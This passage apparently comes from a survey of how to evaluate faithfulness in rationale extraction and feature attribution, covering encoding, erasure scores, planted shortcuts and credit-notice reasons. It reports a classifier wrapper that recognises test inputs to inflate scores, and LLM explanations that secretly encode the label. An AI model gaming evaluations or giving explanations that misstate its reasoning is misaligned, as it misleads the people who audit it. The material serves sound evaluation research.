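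An obvious worry is that the attacker will choose genuine praise from a mostly negative review, and the predictor will learn to ignore praise. The paper answers that genuine praise should be at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Suppose the selector takes a phrase from positive reviews with frequency $a$, and the attacker takes it from negative reviews with frequency $b\le a$. The predictor's target is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so its best output is

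$$\frac{a+0.5\,b}{a+b}\ge 0.75.$$

The predictor still classifies the phrase as positive, though with less confidence than the data may justify.

Adding the attacker to a standard selector and predictor improved agreement with human-marked words in all twelve comparisons on beer and hotel reviews. The gain in F1 ranged from 0.9 points for a beer's palate to 13.6 points for hotel service (from 33.5 to 47.1). Each result comes from one random seed, and such scores can vary by ten points between seeds, so the consistency across comparisons is more convincing than the size of any one gain.

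The attacker succeeded very often against ordinary predictors, but only about half the time, no better than guessing, against predictors trained to resist it. However, those predictors had trained against an attacker of the same kind. A newly trained attacker may succeed where the original fails, as Elazar and Goldberg found with adversaries for demographic information.

Holvoet's remedy is an added loss that penalises the squared difference between the predictor's output and that of a frozen full-text classifier on the same rationale, so the predictor can't gain much from a code that the frozen classifier doesn't recognise. Holvoet measures encoding by how much more accurate the predictor is than the frozen classifier on the same rationales. The added loss reduced this gap, on average, from 0.21 to 0.08 with 10 per cent of the text selected, and from 0.11 to 0.03 with 20 per cent. With this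 loss, the selectors kept between 60 and 98 per cent of the claim.

The improvement was not uniform. Among models that selected 10 per cent of the text, the run with the best validation accuracy had a gap of 0.03 without the added loss and 0.12 with it. The frozen classifier is also an imperfect test, because it was trained on full texts and may give odd predictions on fragments.

### Predictors trained on random masks

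Training the extractor and the second classifier separately, as in FRESH, removes the feedback that strengthens an accidental code for the label, because the extractor gets no training signal from the classifier. But the classifier trains on the extractor's selections, so it can still learn whatever their positions reveal about the label. Requiring a span of fixed length rules out codes based on the number of words, but a 40-word span can start in 161 places in a 200-word text, so its position can still encode the label.

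Human readers haven't learned any such code, so their accuracy gives some idea of how much the words themselves reveal about the label. Jain and colleagues showed people rationales from 100 texts per dataset. People classified 92 per cent of the film reviews correctly with unbroken spans from FRESH, and 84 per cent with random spans of the same length. On MultiRC, the figures were 69 and 65 per cent, a difference well within sampling error.

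ROAR, an earlier evaluation method, trains a new classifier on the selected features, so it can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. These masks contain no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from the feature values. Ideally, it outputs the true probability of each class given those values. If EVAL-X is much less accurate on a model's rationales than the model itself is, the model probably uses a code.

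REAL-X trains its own predictor in the same way, while the selector learns to choose features that help the predictor. BASE-X, a comparison method, has the same selector but trains its predictor on the selected features, as L2X and INVASE do. The table gives these methods' accuracy on the handwritten digits.

| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
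| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On L2X's selections, EVAL-X does about as well as guessing among ten digits. The large difference between BASE-X and REAL-X comes from how the predictor is trained. On chest X-rays showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75 to 54 per cent. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by how well the selected regions supported a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best was 2.29.

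It is a matter of judgement how large a fall should count as evidence of encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) uses a threshold of 10 per cent. By that test, REAL-X passes on the digits and the other three methods fail. A fall can also occur without encoding. Random masks keep about 100 words of a 200-word text, with a standard deviation of 7, so the evaluator will practically never train on a rationale of 20 words and may predict poorly from one. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results, but a long text has too many subsets to train a model for each.

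### Selective omission

A predictor trained on random masks ignores arbitrary codes, but the selector can still mislead by choosing which true values to show. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example in which two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the task is to predict their sum. The third column below gives the example's selections, which let a predictor trained on them recover every sum. The last two columns add a selector that works with an ideal outside predictor that has never learned a code.

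| $x_1,x_2$ | Sum | Shown, with a code | Shown to an outside predictor | Its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | $x_1=1$ | $x_1=1$ | 1.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | $x_2=1$ | Nothing | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | $x_2=0$ | Nothing | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | Nothing | $x_1=0$ | 0.5 |

The outside predictor outputs the correct average for whatever it sees. Its mean squared error is 0.125, with half a feature shown on average. If the choice of what to show revealed nothing about the hidden values, each hidden feature would add 0.25 to the error, for a total of 0.375. The error is lower because the selector looks at both features, then shows the one feature, or none, that brings the output closest to the sum.

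Oosterhuis and colleagues give a formal definition of this problem. With $S$ as the set of selected features, a selector has no *label leakage* if

$$p(y\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose }S).$$

A selector has no *feature leakage* if the same holds with the hidden features in place of $y$. It provably avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of choosing $S$ depends only on the values in $S$.

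They then tested existing methods on ten yes-or-no features, where they could calculate the lowest error possible without leakage at each rationale length. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all had lower errors than this. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten. REAL-X leaked the label even though its predictor had been trained on random masks to prevent this.

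Their own method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses only the features already revealed to choose whether to stop or which feature to reveal next. It never hides a feature again. Hidden values therefore can't affect the selection. On three synthetic tasks with a deciding feature like troponin, SUWR kept that feature every time and predicted better on new data than the other four methods.

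The drawback is that SUWR must choose its first feature with the same probabilities for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this is unavoidable when a method selects a single feature and every combination of feature values is possible. It may be tolerable for small images, where the centre is usually informative. For text, it means choosing a word position before reading anything, and their experiments include no text. The definition also rules out ordinary searching. If a selector looks for "excellent" and shows "cold" only when "excellent" is absent, then showing "cold" reveals that absence, which counts as leakage.

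Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) also define encoding through conditional dependence in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if knowing which inputs it selected still helps predict the label once the values of those inputs are known. An explanation that doesn't encode must contain all the informative inputs used to produce it, so it can't leave out the troponin level. They prove that ROAR, FRESH (used as a score) and EVAL-X can fail to rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. The two-feature example shows how EVAL-X can fail, since the misleading selector gets a lower error than any leak-free selector that shows as few features. Their alternative score, STRIPE-X, ranks the two kinds correctly.

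Post-hoc rationales can omit evidence in the same way, even without a jointly trained predictor. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines methods that score features by their support for one chosen class, as most popular attribution methods do. In one example, a hospital note contains "denies chest pain", and the full note implies a 55 per cent chance that the patient will return to hospital. A rationale for the class *readmitted* can leave out "denies", which raises the apparent chance to 80 per cent. If the method uses the correct label to choose the class, the rationale can predict that label better than the full text does. Using the model's own prediction instead prevents this on average, but the rationale can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is. *Don't be fooled* recommends methods that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to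 their full-text values.

Rationales written by large language models can have the same problem, because the model reads the whole text before it picks out words. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* applies STRIPE-X to a language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews. The explanations encoded the label even though the model was prompted to avoid encoding.

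## What the erasure scores measure on a fixed classifier

Anyone who can run a classifier can use ERASER's two erasure scores, sufficiency and completeness, to test a post-hoc rationale for one of its predictions, without a second model or a human judge. DeYoung and colleagues offered the scores as a starting point and left open how best to measure faithfulness. Later work has found several ways an unfaithful rationale can score well.

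### The first ERASER results

DeYoung and colleagues scored four ways of ranking tokens. The first used the classifier's attention weights, and the second used gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token. The third used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with words missing. The fourth ranked tokens at random. The classifiers in the next table combined BERT with a recurrent network. Agreement with human marks is the area under the precision–recall curve, and the erasure scores are averages over ERASER's five rationale lengths.

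| Dataset | Ranking | Agreement with human marks | Completeness score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Movies | Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Movies | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Movies | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | Gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
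| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, the tokens chosen by each of the three methods preserved the prediction much better than random tokens did. On e-SNLI's sentence pairs, the tokens with the most attention preserved it less well than random ones. Attention had the lowest completeness of the three methods on all seven ERASER datasets, but it agreed best with human marks on five. DeYoung and colleagues took this as a sign that attention gives plausible explanations that aren't faithful.

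LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it estimates importance from the classifier's outputs on texts with words removed, and the erasure scores test its ranking on the same kind of text. It can therefore score well even if the classifier treats such texts differently from whole reviews. The e-SNLI inputs average only 16 tokens, so their rationales contain at most eight words and often just one or two, even though the classifier was trained on complete sentence pairs.

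The two datasets with the longest documents were less informative. The classifiers' F1 was below 0.5 on both, and no method scored above 0.05 on completeness. If a classifier assigns a low probability to its prediction, removing even a good rationale can't lower that probability much.

### Texts unlike the training data

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

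Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and then trains a new network from scratch. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletion, the top-ranked pixels were informative. By this test, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

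Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the rankings. Accuracy may also stay high until every copy of redundant evidence is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the method is also persistently biased towards blurry importance maps.

A toy example from Hooker and colleagues shows how differently fixed and retrained models can respond to erasure. The data have 16 features, which all share a source of noise, but only four carry information about the label. When the twelve uninformative features are removed first, a fixed linear model quickly loses accuracy, while retrained models lose none until all twelve are gone. A least-squares model gives weight to the twelve features because they let it subtract the shared noise from the other four, so deleting them damages that model. Hooker and colleagues treat the fixed model's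 loss of accuracy as a failure of the test, but it correctly shows that the model uses the twelve features, even though they carry no information about the label.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a similar point in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For a given classifier, removing the words certainly caused the fall in confidence, but they object to how people interpret that fall. People expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. BERT saw no such tokens in that training data, so its output for a mask token depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings.

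Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random tokens from the inputs of ordinary classifiers. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or hid them from the network's attention. On film-review sentences, setting the word vectors to zero reduced accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens. Averaging the output over plausible replacement words often reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method. They use accuracy to estimate how familiar the altered texts are to the classifier, but this last result suggests that the estimate is rough, because replacement words produce fairly natural sentences but can also introduce evidence for the wrong class.

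Their fix is to add a copy of every text to the training data, keeping only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens. Test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on texts with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points. The next table shows how this changed the erasure scores on SNLI. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. Local search starts from random sets and improves them step by step.

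| Method | Sufficiency score, ordinary classifier | Sufficiency score, repaired classifier | Completeness score, ordinary classifier | Completeness score, repaired classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.271 | 0.822 | 0.753 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.438 | 0.329 | 0.340 | 0.432 |
| Anchors | 0.119 | 0.310 | 0.557 | 0.489 |
| Random search | −0.015 | 0.154 | 0.874 | 0.846 |
| Local search | −0.017 | 0.142 | 0.880 | 0.862 |

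The repair changes the methods' ranking as well as their scores. Anchors has better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary classifier but worse on the repaired one. On the ordinary classifier, random search finds fragments that support the prediction slightly better than the whole text does. With about a thousand attempts per explanation, some fragment will probably push the ordinary classifier to high confidence, so a near-perfect sufficiency score is weak evidence that the fragment mattered in the original text.

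Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets and both kinds of classifier. Search can also show how much a score could be improved. On BoolQ, local search reached a completeness of 0.728, compared with LIME's seemingly high 0.520 on the same classifiers.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the repair to rationales of any length. They mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch and leave the other half intact. They then compare the network's internal activations on the masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. This check can show that a text is unfamiliar to the network, but can't prove that it is familiar.

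To score an importance measure, Madsen and colleagues mask the top-ranked tokens, re-rank the rest, and repeat until all are masked. They count the measure as faithful if performance falls below the level under random masking. Re-ranking at each step accounts for redundancy, since masking one complaint in a review makes the next one more important. But the resulting curve reflects how a method performs over a series of altered texts, while the user saw a single rationale for the original. On 16 datasets, importance measures that themselves mask tokens generally did better than gradients, perhaps for the same reason that LIME did well in 2020.

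Both repairs change how the classifier is trained, so they are no help to an auditor who has to explain one already in use.

### The classifier's default prediction

The erasure scores depend on what the classifier outputs for an empty text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* gives an example from a dataset of Wikipedia comments. The comment "makes sense . have a good one ." contains no personal attack, so people marked nothing in it. The classifier predicts *no attack* for both the comment and an empty input, so the empty rationale has a nearly perfect sufficiency score of 0.029 and a completeness score of 0.

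Carton and colleagues correct for this with the *null difference* $N$, the fall in the predicted class's probability when the whole text disappears. If $d$ is the sufficiency score and $c$ the completeness score, their normalised versions amount to

$$\text{normalised sufficiency}=1-\frac{\max(0,d)}{N},\qquad \text{normalised completeness}=\frac{\max(0,c)}{N},$$

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. Higher is better for both.

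In the restaurant review, the rationale "cold" had a sufficiency score of 0.12 and a completeness score of 0.14, and the classifier gave *negative* a probability of 0.92 on the full text. If it gives 0.30 on an empty text, then $N=0.62$ and the normalised scores are 0.81 and 0.23, so "cold" is fairly sufficient but far from complete. If it gives 0.85 on an empty text, then $N=0.07$ and the normalised scores are 0 and 1. With the same raw scores, "cold" alone now provides none of the full text's support for *negative*, but removing it eliminates all of that support.

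Normalisation greatly lowered the sufficiency of human rationales for the *no attack* class. On FEVER, removing the human rationale had hurt predictions of *refutes* more than predictions of *supports*. Normalisation removed most of this difference, which had come from the classifier's default prediction. Differences between the classes remained on Movies and MultiRC.

The correction is unstable when $N$ is small and undefined when $N$ is zero, as it is for a class that the classifier predicts by default. The classifier may predict such a class because the text contains no insults, which no selection of words from the text can show.

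Normalised scores still depend heavily on the classifier. In training runs of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, accuracy settled after the first pass through the data, but the sufficiency of the same human rationales on FEVER kept changing. Confidence can also fall without accuracy falling. On MultiRC, RoBERTa became less confident in its original predictions but more accurate when shown only the human rationales.

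### Rationale length

Like the training penalties for sufficiency and completeness, the normalised scores favour the full text, which always gets a perfect result on both. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), both scores improved as the share of top-ranked tokens rose from 1 to 100 per cent. A score therefore means little without the rationale's length. ERASER's first option is to cut rationales off at the average length of human rationales, which differs between datasets. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that this makes scores incomparable across datasets. Averaging over fixed percentages avoids the problem, but it requires a ranking of the tokens, which methods that output a finished set may not provide.

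*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* compares methods whose rationales differ in length. The classifier predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, with an F1 of 0.77 on full texts. One of the methods is Brinner and Zarrieß's mask optimisation. Another is an ensemble that draws candidate rationales from several attribution methods and keeps those whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

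| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised completeness | F1, rationale alone | F1, rationale removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Ensemble | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The normalised scores largely reflect what each method optimises. Mask optimisation searches for rationales that are both sufficient and complete, and leads on both scores. The ensemble selects rationales by the effect of removing them, and does well only on completeness. Attention hardly differs from random on either score, yet its rationales give by far the best classification F1. Part of this discrepancy arises because the normalised scores measure the classifier's confidence in its own prediction, while F1 measures whether the prediction matches the correct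 label.

Mask optimisation may lead partly because its rationales are longer. In ten cases that legal experts examined, it selected 5,183 tokens in 168 fragments, while one of the experts selected 3,959 tokens in 91 passages. When the researchers removed equal shares of tokens and retrained the classifier, attention did best, and the ensemble did better than mask optimisation. A second expert judged that the rationales from mask optimisation neither supported the finding of a violation nor sufficed for it in seven of the ten cases, and judged the same of the ensemble's rationales in nine. Many of the fragments were strings such as "stated that, based". The expert was judging plausibility, and a classifier may well respond to such strings, but a high score is weak evidence that a lawyer could use the rationale.

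### Graded importance

Two methods may both rank "cold" and "ignored" highest, but one weights them equally and the other gives nearly all the weight to "cold". Deleting both words gives the two methods the same score. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore erase part of each token, by an amount that depends on its importance. The classifier represents a token as a vector of several hundred numbers. If the token's importance is $a$, soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability $a$, and soft completeness keeps it with probability $1-a$. Both set the remaining numbers to zero.

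They compared the soft and hard scores using *diagnosticity*, a measure that Chun Sik Chan and others proposed in 2022. It is the share of cases in which a score rates an attribution method's explanation above a random one for the same text. Soft erasure raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for completeness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

The hard scores and soft sufficiency did worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, and soft completeness did barely better. Ties may explain part of this, because they count as failures and both scores can create them by treating every rise in confidence as zero. Diagnosticity also relies on the assumption that attribution methods are usually more faithful than random numbers, which the ROAR results put in doubt. If it is wrong, a low value may come from the attribution method rather than the score.

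The choice of score also changed which method looked best. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a neutral input. It had the highest diagnosticity of five methods under soft completeness (0.561) but the second lowest under hard completeness (0.372).

Soft erasure also depends on the scale of the importance scores, because it uses them directly as probabilities. Attention weights that add up to 1 over a 300-token text average about 0.003. Without rescaling, soft sufficiency will erase almost the entire text.

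*Noiser* (2025) uses the soft scores to evaluate explanations of large language models and adds the two together. Rationales with very different scores can then have the same sum. In the four-word text, where either $\{a,b\}$ or $\{c,d\}$ triggers the prediction, $\{a,b\}$ has a normalised sufficiency of 1 and a normalised completeness of 0, while $\{a,c\}$ has a sufficiency of 0 and a completeness of 1, so both sums are 1.

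### Classifiers that recognise the test

Rationales and complements (texts with their rationales removed) look so unlike whole texts that a network can learn to recognise them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* exploits this with a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. A second BERT model learns to tell whether an input is a whole review, a rationale or a complement. For rationales and complements, it also learns which class the classifier had predicted. The wrapper returns the classifier's usual output for a whole review, but gives the predicted class a probability of 1 for a rationale and 0 for a complement.

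The next table shows the results on Movies when the rationale is the top 10 per cent of tokens. Classification F1 was 92.4 per cent with and without the wrapper.

| Ranking | Completeness score, ordinary | Completeness score, wrapped | Sufficiency score, ordinary | Sufficiency score, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

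Completeness improves far more than sufficiency because it had more room to improve on the ordinary classifier. That classifier's average confidence was already 85.8 per cent on the rationales alone, and still 77.7 per cent on the reviews without them. With the wrapper, random tokens score better on both measures than LIME does on the ordinary classifier.

Scores can be inflated unintentionally. The UNIREX penalties, for example, raised completeness even for random importance scores. Comparing erasure scores between classifiers is therefore risky, particularly if one of them has trained on such inputs. Comparing several methods on one ordinary classifier avoids this problem. The EVAL-X evaluator isn't a safe alternative, because the same paper shows that two simple ways of encoding the label get the best possible scores from it.

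### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

The scores can disagree even without these distortions. The proof by Shanklin and colleagues that sufficiency and completeness can reverse each other's rankings also covers a third criterion, *infidelity*, which treats importance numbers as forecasts. If $\phi$ is the list of importance numbers, $I$ a random change to the input and $s$ the classifier's score for the predicted class, then

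$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

It is low when the importance numbers correctly predict how far the score falls after each change.

Their proof uses an input with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity tests these single removals, while the other two criteria test the two features that each explanation ranks highest.

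| Importance numbers | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Completeness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features alone preserve only 1 of the 20 points. The classifier behaves normally in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows that such reversals can happen but doesn't measure how often.

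Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because they test different claims. They describe eight criteria by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Completeness, for example, compares the input with one altered copy and counts a fall in the score as favourable. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the classifier, but highlighting words could mean either that the classifier depends on them or that they are sufficient for its prediction. On this view, the choice of which claim to test must depend on what the explanation is for.

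### The reasons in a credit notice

The main case is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in the predicted log-odds of default among the applicant's characteristics. The notice names the characteristics with the largest shares.

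Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, so the first two characteristics get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

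The erasure criteria can be applied to the same example, with the approved profile as the filler and log-odds in place of probability.

| Reasons in the notice | Average Shapley share | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Completeness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, credit use | 2.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Credit history, credit use | 2 | 5.5 | 4 |

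The Shapley notice is the most sufficient of the three, but the notice that mentions credit use is the most complete. An applicant who wants to find errors or improve the next application has reason to prefer the more complete notice. But Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank characteristics by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two characteristics is bad, and both are bad, correcting one doesn't remove the penalty, so this ranking would give neither any weight.

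The purpose of the notice is a clearer guide to choosing the reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the comparison should be with someone who only just qualified. The regulation's official interpretation includes this kind of comparison as an example. The Wells Fargo method allows such a profile, but its illustration uses a favourable one at the 75th percentile of every characteristic.

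### Different claims or worse measurements

A rival view is that the criteria are all meant to measure the same property and some measure it badly. If so, the remedy is to test the metrics and discard the unreliable ones. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and others, which concluded that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite work from 2020 that applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for image explanations and found that the metrics did not measure the same thing, a finding consistent with either view.

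Against the rival view, Shanklin and colleagues argue that their framework reproduces each criterion exactly, so the criteria differ in the quantity they define, not in how accurately they compute it. This is not a strong reply, because a critic can accept that completeness is precisely defined and still think it a poor guide to what the classifier used. The framework also covers only criteria that depend on the classifier's outputs for the original and altered inputs. This excludes ROAR and any criterion based on the network's internal computation, so the common standard that Shanklin and colleagues find is partly a result of which criteria they included.

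Their argument from the ambiguity of highlighted words is more convincing, at least for sufficiency and completeness. In the restaurant review, "ignored us all evening" is enough for the classifier to make its prediction, but the classifier makes the same prediction when the phrase is removed. Both findings are correct, so better measurement would not resolve the difference between them.

The rival view better explains disagreements between versions of a single criterion. Deleting a word, masking it and setting its vector to zero are all meant to show how the classifier performs without it, yet Hase and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to ten points between them. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this, accepting that the choice of filler may be part of the claim in some settings and a source of measurement error in others.

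## Whether the selected tokens are the ones the model uses

Disagreements between metrics are hard to settle when nobody knows which words a classifier used. To create a case where this is known, researchers can plant a clue in the training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check whether an extraction method finds it.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted invented tokens in two sets of film reviews (SST2 and IMDB) and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They used three rules. Under the first, a token such as "#1" determines the class by itself. Under the second, it does so only if another special token is present. Under the third, the class depends on whether "#0" comes before "#1". To create extra training examples, they copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions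 and changed the label to fit the rule.

Two checks confirmed that the classifiers relied on the planted tokens. Classifiers trained on the mixed data correctly labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new reviews containing the tokens, while those trained on the original data got 50 per cent right. However, the planted label matches the real sentiment of many of these reviews, so ordinary words may also have supported the prediction. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on reviews where the planted label and the real sentiment always conflicted, and the results were very similar.

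The next table shows how often BERT's planted tokens ranked first for the first rule and in the top two for the others. Gradient length is the size of the gradient at each token. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's vector.

| Method | SST2, single token | SST2, token in context | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, single token | IMDB, token in context | IMDB, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
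| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Changing the neutral input for Integrated Gradients from mask tokens to padding lowered the method's score on single-token shortcuts in IMDB from 0.99 to 0.28. The model's architecture affects scores just as much. On LSTMs, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, while gradient length scored only about 0.5 on all two-token rules, which usually means it found one token and missed the other.

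LIME had better erasure scores than gradients on ERASER's film reviews and sentence pairs, but in the planted test gradient length beats LIME on every two-token rule. The comparison is loose because the classifiers and the gradient methods differ. The erasure scores may also favor LIME because it is fitted to texts with missing words, an advantage it doesn't have in the planted test. Gradient length ignores whether a word counts for or against the class, so in the restaurant review it could rank "pretty" as high as "cold". That helps in finding a shortcut but not in explaining why the class is *negative*.

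Under the two-token rules, a rationale can also score as complete when it contains only one of the two tokens the prediction depends on. If the planted label contradicts the review, deleting either token breaks the rule and flips the prediction.

### Actor names in GPT-2

Few real shortcuts determine the class as completely as these invented tokens. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested a weaker shortcut in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They changed actor names in about 0.3 per cent of nearly 25,000 IMDB training excerpts, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify the excerpts and swapped the names in the test set.

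| Test reviews | With the "positive" actor | With the original name | With the "negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% correct | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% correct | 69.9% | 87.4% |

At this frequency the name is one of several influences, since the model still correctly classifies more than half of the positive reviews that contain the "negative" actor. An extraction method that never ranks the name highly must be missing part of what the model uses, but we can't tell from the table how high the name should rank in any one review. When 1 per cent of the training data contained a shortcut, the model misclassified every review that had the wrong actor.

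Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect inside the network. They ran the model on a review containing a random name, but replaced some of its internal activations with those from the same review containing the "negative" actor's name. Replacing activations along one route, from the first layer to a few attention heads near the output, reproduced 11.0 points of the 19.5-point fall in accuracy on positive reviews. Disabling these heads greatly reduced the effect of the names and changed little else. These methods avoid a weakness of the erasure scores because every input is a complete review.

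They used the finding to build an attribution method that traces the output of such heads back to the input tokens, and they report that it detects shortcuts well. It may work less well for predictions that depend on many words in combination, because it relies on these heads settling on a label early.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses planted evidence to test attribution to features inside a language model. It compares sentences with and without an inserted sentiment word. The internal features whose activation changes must carry the word's effect, so a good attribution method should rank them above those that don't change. The paper first checks that the model's output moves in the expected direction, since otherwise there would be no effect to attribute.

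### Data with known relevant features

Researchers can also generate synthetic data, so that they know which features determine the label. In one of Jethani and colleagues' synthetic datasets, each example has eleven random numbers. The sign of the eleventh determines whether the label's probability depends on the first two or the next four.

| Method | Eleventh feature selected | Relevant features selected | Selected features that are irrelevant | Accuracy |
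|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 98.4% | 10.7% | 70.1% |
| L2X | 24.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% | 67.1% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 71.3% |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 84.7% | 1.3% | 71.0% |

INVASE's and BASE-X's predictors are slightly more accurate than REAL-X's, even though the two methods usually leave out the feature that determines which others matter. Measuring sufficiency by predictor accuracy, as is common, would therefore rank the less informative rationales higher. REAL-X selects nearly all the relevant features but also more irrelevant ones.

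In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested rationales, attention and saliency maps on datasets modified so that the relevant features were known. They reported several deficiencies and recommended testing new methods this way before deployment.

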